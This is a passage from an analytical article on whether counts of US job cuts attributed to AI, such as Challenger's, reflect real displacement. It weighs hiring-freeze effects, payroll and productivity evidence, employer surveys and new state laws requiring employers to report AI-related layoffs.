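| An employer does not replace people who leave | Only if it announces a cut | No |
| A company does not renew a freelancer's contract | Rarely | No |
| A company drops a supplier abroad | Rarely | No |
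| An employer decides not to create a new job | Only if it announces a cut | No |

A ten-person accountancy firm that replaces its bookkeeper with software is too small to be required to give the government notice of a layoff, and it has no investors to inform. The official figures would include the dismissal but not the reason for it.

Contractors can lose work even when a company keeps all its employees. The language-learning company Duolingo chose not to renew about 10% of its contractors in January 2024. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that "part of that could be attributed to AI" but said the change was not a "straight replacement" and affected no full-time employees. Challenger's treatment of contractors may vary, since it seems to have counted Procter & Gamble's plan, which included contractors, at close to full size.

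A count of US job losses should leave out jobs lost at suppliers abroad. If a US company ends its contract with an overseas call centre because a chatbot now answers the calls, hundreds of people may lose their jobs, but those jobs were not in the US.

Hiring freezes are probably the figure's most important omission. Klarna announced one in December 2023, when Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the company needed "fewer people to do the same thing". Taylor expected many employers to do this quietly: "They will have replaced you without making a big announcement." In November 2025 Andy Challenger listed AI adoption, weaker spending and rising costs as causes of "belt-tightening and hiring freezes", according to The Washington Times (2025).

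### A firm that stops replacing leavers

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. Each year 100 of them resign or retire, and the company normally hires 100 people to replace them. One year it finds that AI can do the work of those who left, so it hires nobody and ends the year with 900 employees.

The company has not dismissed anyone or announced any cuts, so it adds nothing to the Challenger tally. Official statistics show 100 resignations and retirements, as in any other year, and no layoffs. If a competitor of the same size dismisses 100 people and cites AI as the reason, the AI count rises by 100. Yet both companies have shed 100 jobs that would still exist if they had not adopted AI.

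If 550 companies like the one that stopped hiring each shed 100 jobs in a year, the loss would be 55,000 jobs, equal to the total count of AI job cuts for 2025. Each company would otherwise have hired 100 applicants, who have no way of knowing that they lost out.

Challenger's count leaves out the 100 jobs because the company made no announcement. Challenger could have counted them, even without dismissals, if the company had announced a plan to shrink by attrition.

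### The missing white-collar jobs

If many employers are doing this, employment should grow more slowly without a rise in layoffs. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, describes this pattern in white-collar work. Its researchers wrote that "the missing workers aren't being laid off" but are "not being hired in the first place."

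*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* compares white-collar employment with its growth path from 2005 to 2019. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), that path would have led to about 33.4 million jobs, but there are only about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so jobs in the shortfall are ones that employers would have added if employment had stayed on that path.

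The shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is about seven times the 214,218 cuts that Challenger attributed to AI from 2023 to November 2026. AI may not be responsible for all of it. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the unwinding of heavy hiring during the pandemic may have contributed. The decline also began in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, when probably few employers had AI that could replace many staff. But a correction after over-hiring would be more likely to return employment to its earlier path than to leave it lower.

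The report's figures on job postings are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while across the broader economy it had barely changed. This fits the idea that AI is reducing demand for beginners, but the difference is fairly small, and these industries may differ from others in many other ways.

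### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect, then compares how employment in each group has changed since November 2022.

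Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, employment in them would be at 110% of its 2022 level, but it is at 89%:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would otherwise be, compared with 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job displacement. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

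The gap reflects a difference in hiring that emerged after 2022, rather than layoffs. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, for any reason, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Challenger's tally would therefore miss most of the gap even if employers announced every layoff and gave the true reason.

The gap is serious for young people looking for work but small compared with total employment. Of every 1,000 workers in the sample, fewer than 100 were aged 22 to 25, and about 57% of that age group worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Among those workers, at most 57 per 1,000, a 21-percentage-point difference in growth over more than three years comes to about 12 jobs per 1,000 workers in the sample, or at most 60,000 jobs in a sample of up to 5 million.

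This is close to the AI count for all US employers in 2025. If AI caused even half of the gap, unannounced losses at these firms alone could add substantially to that count.

In September 2026, the US Census Bureau published Orr, Tucker and Warren's *Graduating Into Disruption*, a study of new graduates. It estimated each college major's exposure to AI from the jobs its graduates usually took before the technology spread. According to the bureau's summary, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13% among graduates of the most exposed majors. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

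Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. The two results are compatible. An employer can pay new recruits as much as before while hiring fewer of them, and the graduates it turns away may take lower-paid work elsewhere.

### The dispute over cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study does not estimate how much of the gap AI caused. They tested several other explanations, with mixed results.

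Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes this figure, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it to 9 points, with much weaker statistical support.

The education result is hard to interpret because the payroll data can't distinguish between two possible explanations. AI may be best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Or demand for graduates may have weakened for other reasons, such as disruption to their education during the pandemic.

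Another difficulty is that the occupations most exposed to AI were already in relative decline before ChatGPT. Among young workers, employment in these occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones during the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic gain. The remaining 17 came after November 2022 and took relative employment well below its earlier level, which a simple post-pandemic correction would not explain.

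The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national household survey run by the government. It shows a gap of 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP sample. The two sources' figures are close for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Some of the jobs missing from ADP's clients may have moved to firms outside the sample, in which case the economy as a whole has lost fewer of them.

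Remote work is another possible cause, because managers may find it harder to train beginners at a distance. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explains a significant part of the link between AI exposure and weaker employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with ADP data and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in junior hiring.

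The best evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues classified occupations by whether people mostly used the AI model Claude to do tasks for them or to help with them. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where Claude mainly did the tasks, but not in those where it mainly helped. Interest rates, education and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

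Other researchers doubt that AI is having much effect on hiring. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) found that AI exposure did not appear to be driving the weak job market for young graduates. According to the Financial Times article in The Irish Times, the Budget Lab at Yale found little difference in hiring, wages or job growth between AI-exposed occupations and others. The article also mentions research in which the companies that used AI most intensively hired 10% more workers than before they adopted it.

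Lisa Simon, chief economist at Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that AI was "enabling a lot of the hiring decline", because staff could do slightly more and companies had "got away with not hiring at the usual rate". She did not find the big layoff announcements very credible. If she is right, the AI count wrongly includes many cuts and misses much of AI's effect on employment.

### From a low count to a low share

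The count leaves out unannounced job losses, but those have many causes too. AI's true share is higher than 4.5% only if AI caused a larger share of the unannounced losses than of the announced ones.

Suppose that announced cuts make up 6% of all job losses and that AI really caused 4.5% of them. AI's share of all job losses is then:

(0.06 × 4.5%) + (0.94 × AI's share of unannounced losses)

AI's overall share of job losses would be 1.2% if it caused 1% of the unannounced losses, and 9.7% if it caused 10% of them. The announced cuts contribute less than 0.3 percentage points in either case, so the overall share depends almost entirely on how many of the unannounced losses, which have no stated reason, were caused by AI.

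AI's share is probably lower among unannounced dismissals than among announced ones. These include the end of seasonal work, firings for poor performance and layoffs at restaurants and building firms, few of which can have much to do with AI. The share could well be higher among unfilled jobs, because not replacing workers who leave is a cheap and quiet way to benefit from AI. But a fair calculation would also have to count the jobs that employers left unfilled because of weak sales or high interest rates.

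The Burning Glass figures show that the count of job losses attributed to AI could rise substantially even if AI caused only a small share of the shortfall. If AI caused a tenth of the 1.5 million missing jobs, that would add 150,000 to the total attributed to it since 2023, an increase of 70%.

Productivity figures put some limit on how much silent displacement there can be. A company that keeps up its output with 900 workers instead of 1,000 raises output per worker by 11%. If this were common, national productivity growth should have risen noticeably, and Oxford Economics found no general acceleration. But a loss of 12 jobs per 1,000 since late 2022, as in the ADP sample, would add only about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would be easy to miss because the figures are volatile.

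## Whether a stated reason shows a cause

An employer's announcement can't show whether AI caused a job cut, because it can't show whether the employer would have made the cut anyway. In July 2026, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection treated stated reasons as causes in *SB 951* (2026), its analysis of a bill on layoff notices. The committee wrote that "AI was responsible for 54,836 announced layoffs" in the US in 2025, but its source was the Challenger tally, which records the reasons employers give.

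### What would have happened without AI

AI displaces a job if the job would still exist had the employer not adopted AI. Measuring displacement therefore requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI, which economists call a *counterfactual*. The AI share involves no such comparison, so it can be higher or lower than the share of cuts that AI caused.

Suppose employers announce 1,000 job cuts and attribute 50 of them to AI. They would have made 30 of those 50 anyway, so AI caused only 20. But AI may also have caused some of the other 950 cuts, and the true share depends on how many:

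| | AI caused 10 of the other 950 | AI caused 80 of the other 950 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-attributed cuts that AI caused | 20 | 20 |
| Other cuts that AI caused | 10 | 80 |
| All cuts that AI caused | 30 | 100 |
| AI share | 5% | 5% |
| Share of cuts that AI caused | 3% | 10% |

If AI caused exactly 30 of the other 950, the AI share would be correct even though 60 cuts had the wrong label.

With the real figures, the errors could easily cancel out. Suppose half of the 54,836 AI-attributed cuts in 2025 would have happened without AI. The 4.5% share would still be right if AI had caused 27,418 of the other 1,151,538 cuts, or 2.4% of them. The share is too high if AI caused fewer of those cuts and too low if it caused more. Nobody has measured either error well enough to know which is the case.

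Cuts with several causes are harder to deal with. Take the retailer that closes a call centre with 1,000 staff after its sales fall and a chatbot starts answering most questions. Depending on what it would have done otherwise, AI displaced a different number of people:

- If weak sales alone would have led it to cut 600 jobs, AI displaced the other 400.
- If weak sales alone would have closed the centre, AI displaced nobody.
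- If it would have kept the centre open with either weak sales or the chatbot alone, AI displaced all 1,000.

In the last case the fall in sales also caused all 1,000 cuts, since none would have happened without it. Adding up the cuts due to each cause would give 2,000. Challenger avoids this double counting by assigning each cut to one reason, but a cut can have more than one cause. There may be no single correct figure for the share of a year's job cuts that was due to AI.

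The date of the comparison matters too. If the retailer would have closed the centre a year later without the chatbot, the staff lost a year of work because of AI, but someone checking two years after the closure would find no difference in jobs.

The retailer's managers can best judge what they would have done without the chatbot, but even they are guessing. Researchers can't observe what would have happened either, so they look for measurable effects that displacement should have, such as changes in productivity or unemployment.

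### The productivity argument

Oxford Economics argued that large-scale replacement of workers by AI would have sped up productivity growth, which had instead been "weak and volatile". Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it rises if AI takes over the work of people who leave and output stays the same. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Oxford Economics attributed an earlier burst of US productivity growth to firms making better use of workers they had held on to after the pandemic, and considered the later slowdown cyclical.

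The argument works only if replacement raises productivity promptly, if the rise is large enough to see, and if the figures are accurate.

The productivity gains from a new technology often take years to appear, as Oxford Economics accepted, but a company that dismisses 100 people and keeps up its output is more productive at once. If AI had already replaced a large number of workers, productivity would have risen without companies having to reorganise first. The exception is a company that cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work later. Its output may fall along with its staff, so workers could then lose their jobs because of AI without any rise in productivity.

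The result also depends on what happens to the displaced workers. If they find equally productive jobs elsewhere, national output rises instead of hours falling, and the productivity gain is about the same. If their new jobs are half as productive, the gain is about half as large.

Size is a much bigger problem. The US has roughly 160 million payroll jobs. If AI had fully replaced everyone in the AI-attributed cuts of January to November 2025, with no loss of output, the effect on output per worker would have been:

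54,694 ÷ 160 million = 0.03%

The main productivity figures cover only nonfarm businesses, which have fewer workers than the whole economy. But even with 120 million jobs, the result would be less than 0.05%, and the published growth rates are rounded to the nearest 0.1%. The AI-attributed cuts of the first eleven months of 2026 would come to about 0.1%.

To add half a percentage point to a year's productivity growth, AI would have to replace about 600,000 to 800,000 workers in that year, or 11 to 15 times the 2025 count. Weak productivity growth is therefore reasonable evidence that AI was not replacing millions of workers. But it can't show whether AI replaced 5,000 people in 2025 or 200,000, so it doesn't help determine whether 4.5% is too high or too low.

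### The productivity figures since the briefing

On 8 January 2026, the day after Oxford Economics published its estimate, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported strong US productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025, at an annualised rate of 4.9%. An annualised rate is how much something would grow in a year if it kept the same pace, so productivity actually rose by about 1.2% in the quarter. Oxford Economics could not have included this figure.

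In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged. This raised its productivity figures, with growth in the third quarter of 2025 now at 5.2%. Some of the weak productivity in the US data available to Oxford Economics therefore came from overestimating hours worked.

Productivity in the third quarter of 2026 is just as hard to pin down:

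| US nonfarm business productivity, third quarter of 2026 | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from the previous quarter, annualised | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Growth from a year earlier | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The first estimates come from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and the revised ones from the December 2026 edition of the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The revision to the annual rate was 0.3 percentage points, more than six times the largest effect the AI-attributed cuts of 2025 could have had.

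The December edition also describes the 4.9% as the highest quarterly rate since the third quarter of 2020. This is true only if the bureau has since lowered its 5.2% figure for the third quarter of 2025. An economist checking whether productivity was accelerating would have got different answers in different months.

Growth over a full year is steadier, and at 2.4% it was close to normal. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019 and by 2.2% a year since 1947. Growth since 2019 has been faster than the 1.5% a year recorded between 2007 and 2019, but this faster period began three years before the release of ChatGPT. On these figures, US productivity growth is no longer "weak", though it is still "volatile", and it shows no clear acceleration that would point to mass replacement.

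Some details fit displacement better. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0% over the year, and their profit per unit of output by 18.7%. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. One would expect figures like these if companies were replacing staff with software and keeping the savings. But in the third quarter, nonfinancial corporations' output grew at an annualised rate of 9.7% and their hours at 0.7%, and one would not expect hours to rise if there were large net job losses. Profits can also rise for many reasons unrelated to AI.

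Even a clear acceleration in productivity growth would not prove that AI was replacing people, because productivity also rises when AI helps workers do more in the same time. The test can only provide evidence against mass replacement, which is how Oxford Economics used it.

### Oxford Economics' later forecast

In *AI dystopia isn't just around the corner*, published on 19 March 2026, Oxford Economics expects AI to raise productivity by around 3% over the next decade and describes job losses attributed to AI as minimal compared with the labour market's normal fluctuations.

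A gain of 3% over ten years is about 0.3% a year, the same size as the revision to the latest annual growth rate. If the forecast is right, AI's effect will be very hard to see in any single year of productivity data. Weak growth in 2025 would fit Oxford Economics' forecast just as well as it would fit AI having no effect.

A small gain in productivity could still cost many people their jobs. If employers used the whole 3% gain to cut staff rather than raise output, they would need about 4.7 million fewer workers by the end of the decade. That would be about 39,000 a month, or 2% to 3% of the 1.5 to 1.8 million US workers who lose their jobs in a typical month, but about three times the monthly average of AI-attributed cuts so far in 2026.

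Oxford Economics does not expect this, because it thinks new technology mostly makes workers more productive and creates other jobs. In a companion briefing from the same day, it also said that if AI lowered inflation and left many people out of work, central banks and governments would probably loosen policy in response. These are reasons to expect total employment to hold up, but they are not evidence that AI displaces few people. A translator who loses her job to software is still displaced, even if a nursing home hires someone else the same week.

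Both briefings appeared before AI became the leading stated reason for job cuts. Challenger's latest figures at the time were for February 2026, when employers had attributed fewer than 5,000 cuts to AI. The number has risen sharply since then, but AI-attributed cuts were still less than 1% of all job losses from January to November, which does not contradict the claim that they are minimal by comparison. However, the January briefing's remark that employers cite other reasons "far more commonly" is out of date for March to July, when employers cited no single reason more often than AI.

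### Asking employers and comparing workers

Several other sources address whether AI was causing job losses. They include surveys of employers and studies that look for patterns among workers without relying on what employers say. Egan summarises several of the surveys in *Generative AI*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff.

| Source | What it asks | Who it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
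| New York State layoff notices | Did "technological innovation or automation" contribute to the layoffs? | More than 160 companies, in roughly the year from March 2025 | None said yes |
| Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey | How are firms that use AI adjusting their workforce? | Firms that use AI | Most are retraining staff, not cutting them |
| UK Business Insights and Conditions Survey | Has the firm reduced its workforce because of AI? | UK firms that use AI | 4% said yes |
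| Duke University survey | Does the company plan AI-related job cuts in 2026? | 750 chief financial officers | 44% of companies did |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis | Has unemployment risen more where firms use AI more? | US sectors | Yes |
| Budget Lab at Yale | Are the mix of jobs and the length of unemployment changing unusually? | US workers | No large change by early 2026 |

The New York result is the most striking and probably the least informative. If AI had contributed to layoffs at 4.5% of the companies, about seven of them should have ticked the box. This is only a rough guide, because the AI share counts jobs rather than companies. The question is also broader than Challenger's, because it covers any technology that contributed to layoffs, so more companies should say yes to it than name AI as their main reason.

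No employer gave "technological innovation or automation" as a reason on New York's form. Instead they gave reasons such as economic circumstances, the loss of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale or a move. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) gives a good explanation. The state changed the form without changing the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. The form also doesn't define "technological innovation or automation", and employers may be unsure whether technology has to be the only reason. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs the company Guardian HR, said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance (Giella, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026).

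Surveys avoid some of these problems because managers answering them have less reason to worry about legal consequences. According to Egan, 23% of UK firms use AI. If 4% of those have cut jobs because of it, that is about 1% of all UK firms. Another British survey, the Decision Maker Panel, found that AI has had little effect on employment so far and is expected to reduce it only slightly in the next few years.

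However, the surveys count firms, so they do not show how many jobs are involved. They also share a weakness with Challenger's tally, because they rely on managers' opinions of whether AI was the cause. They are better evidence of whether employers believe the reasons they give than of whether those reasons are correct.

The Duke survey covered plans for 2026, while the UK surveys mainly covered what had already happened. Their results appear to conflict, but both could be right if few firms had cut jobs because of AI by late 2025 and many more intended to.

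### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

The comparison by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis is the only one in the table that found a link between AI and unemployment. Unemployment was linked both to the amount of AI that firms reported using and to how much AI seemed to speed up the work. The researchers did not rely on employers' stated reasons for job cuts to find this.

But these sectors differ in more than their use of AI. Technology companies were among the first to use AI, but many of them had also hired heavily during the pandemic and suffered when interest rates rose. Unemployment could have risen more in technology than in hospitals, for example, even without AI. Egan found a similar pattern in British data, where new online job postings fell by almost 40% from mid-2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, more than twice the fall in the least exposed. He warns that the most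 exposed occupations may simply be more sensitive to a slowing economy.

Oxford Economics suggests that firms might be cutting wages to pay for AI. This is plausible, but the difference between sectors could also arise if AI were replacing workers directly, or if a slowdown happened to hit the same sectors.

The Budget Lab at Yale measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing, because if AI were eliminating some kinds of work, people should be moving into others faster than usual. The mix had changed since ChatGPT's release, but the pace had not increased enough to suggest a major shift, and people from jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed for longer. Egan adds that the changes began before AI was widely used.

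This is good evidence against the idea that AI was transforming the labour market by early 2026. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI eliminated a few tens of thousands of jobs. If every worker in the 2025 cuts attributed to AI had changed occupation, that would have been about 0.03% of US workers, too few to distinguish from ordinary movement between jobs. The method would also miss a programmer who loses a job to AI at one company and is hired to write code at another.

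Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab told Rogelberg that a recession would be the next big test of whether the finding would last, because it could push companies to adopt AI on a large scale. She also said that any big changes caused by AI would appear in the measures her team was tracking.

### Whether 2026 looks different

These sources mostly support Oxford Economics' view that AI was not eliminating enough jobs in 2025 to matter to the whole economy. The St Louis result is a partial exception, though it is also compatible with a small effect. The evidence is much less precise than the 4.5% figure suggests, because none of these sources could distinguish a loss of 55,000 jobs from one several times larger, or from no loss at all.

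There is less evidence for 2026. The Yale and New York results cover the period before the wave of AI-attributed cuts that began in March, so they cannot show whether that wave reflected a real change. Later evidence suggests that there was still no mass replacement. Productivity growth over the year to the third quarter was close to its long-term average, and in October Lightcast saw no sign of mass replacement in its data. However, employers' plans had grown, and the white-collar jobs shortfall that the Burning Glass Institute measured is large enough that AI could have contributed noticeably to it.

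Job cuts attributed to AI are too few to stand out in national statistics, so the lack of a visible change there is not a reason to dismiss their increase in 2026. But the increase in cuts that employers attribute to AI does not establish that displacement rose by as much.

### Laws on reporting AI layoffs

Better data would have to come from employers, and several US governments have tried to require it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used to ask employers why they had made large layoffs, and included automation among the possible reasons, through its Mass Layoff Statistics programme. That programme ended in 2013, years before companies could attribute layoffs to generative AI.

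| Measure | Status | What employers have to report |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice form | In use since March 2025 | Whether technology or automation contributed, and which technology |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature in 2026, still unsigned on 27 August | Yearly figures on jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI |
| California SB 951 | Signed on 30 September 2026, in force from July 2027 | Which job functions AI or automation will take over, when it is a substantial cause of a mass layoff |
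| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Whether workforce reductions are connected to AI or other technological change |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and in the House in June 2026 | AI-related layoffs, to the Department of Labor |

The federal bill has sponsors from both parties and would cover federal agencies as well as companies, according to Giella. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

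California's law is the most precise about cause. Lawmakers changed its wording several times. The June 2026 version applied only to layoffs that AI or other automation had "caused in whole". The Assembly committee proposed widening this to "in whole or in substantial part", and the final law uses that wording (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). Hardly any layoff has only one cause, so an employer with weak sales and a new chatbot could have left AI out under the earlier wording. Under the final wording, the employer may have to include it, but still has to decide what counts as substantial.

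The law also covers only cases where the technology is "replacing or automating employment positions". A company that cuts its sales team to pay for data centres would not have to report an AI layoff, though Challenger may count it as one. A company that expects AI to take over the work later would probably have to report it, since the notice must list the functions that the technology will automate. California's figures should therefore leave out some of the cuts in Challenger's AI count, but they won't show whether AI can already do the work or the company only expects that it will.

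The law would still not cover much of what employers do with AI. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that it leaves the existing thresholds and penalties unchanged. According to the Assembly committee, those rules apply to employers with at least 75 staff who lay off 50 or more people within 30 days. An earlier version would also have made employers tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Lawmakers removed that requirement, although the clearest evidence of an effect has appeared in hiring. The final law instead calls for a report on AI and hiring from the state's Employment Development Department by January 2028.

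New York's AI Labor Information Act would go further by requiring publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers they had displaced because of AI and how many posts they had chosen not to refill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). They would also report jobs that AI had created. The reports would cover companies that quietly stop replacing people who leave, a reduction that Challenger's count doesn't include.

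All of these measures still collect stated reasons. Employers would be reporting to a government instead of to investors, which changes their incentives but doesn't help them judge what they would have done without AI. Naming AI on an official form brings extra questions and possibly bad publicity, so employers are more likely to leave it out when they are unsure. If investors reward talk of AI, public announcements err toward naming it. Comparing the forms and announcements for the same layoffs would at least show how often companies give governments and investors different reasons.

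To estimate whether AI caused job cuts, researchers would also need information on similar companies that did not adopt it. The New York act comes closest to providing this, because businesses would have to report how they use AI whether or not they had cut any jobs. A researcher could then compare, for example, employment changes at insurers that introduced AI for handling claims in 2027 with those at insurers of the same size that did not. The comparison would be imperfect because companies that adopted AI might differ in other ways, but it would rely on changes in employment rather than employers' stated reasons for cutting jobs. Such a study would need figures for each company, but the act only requires the state to publish totals by industry, region and size of business.
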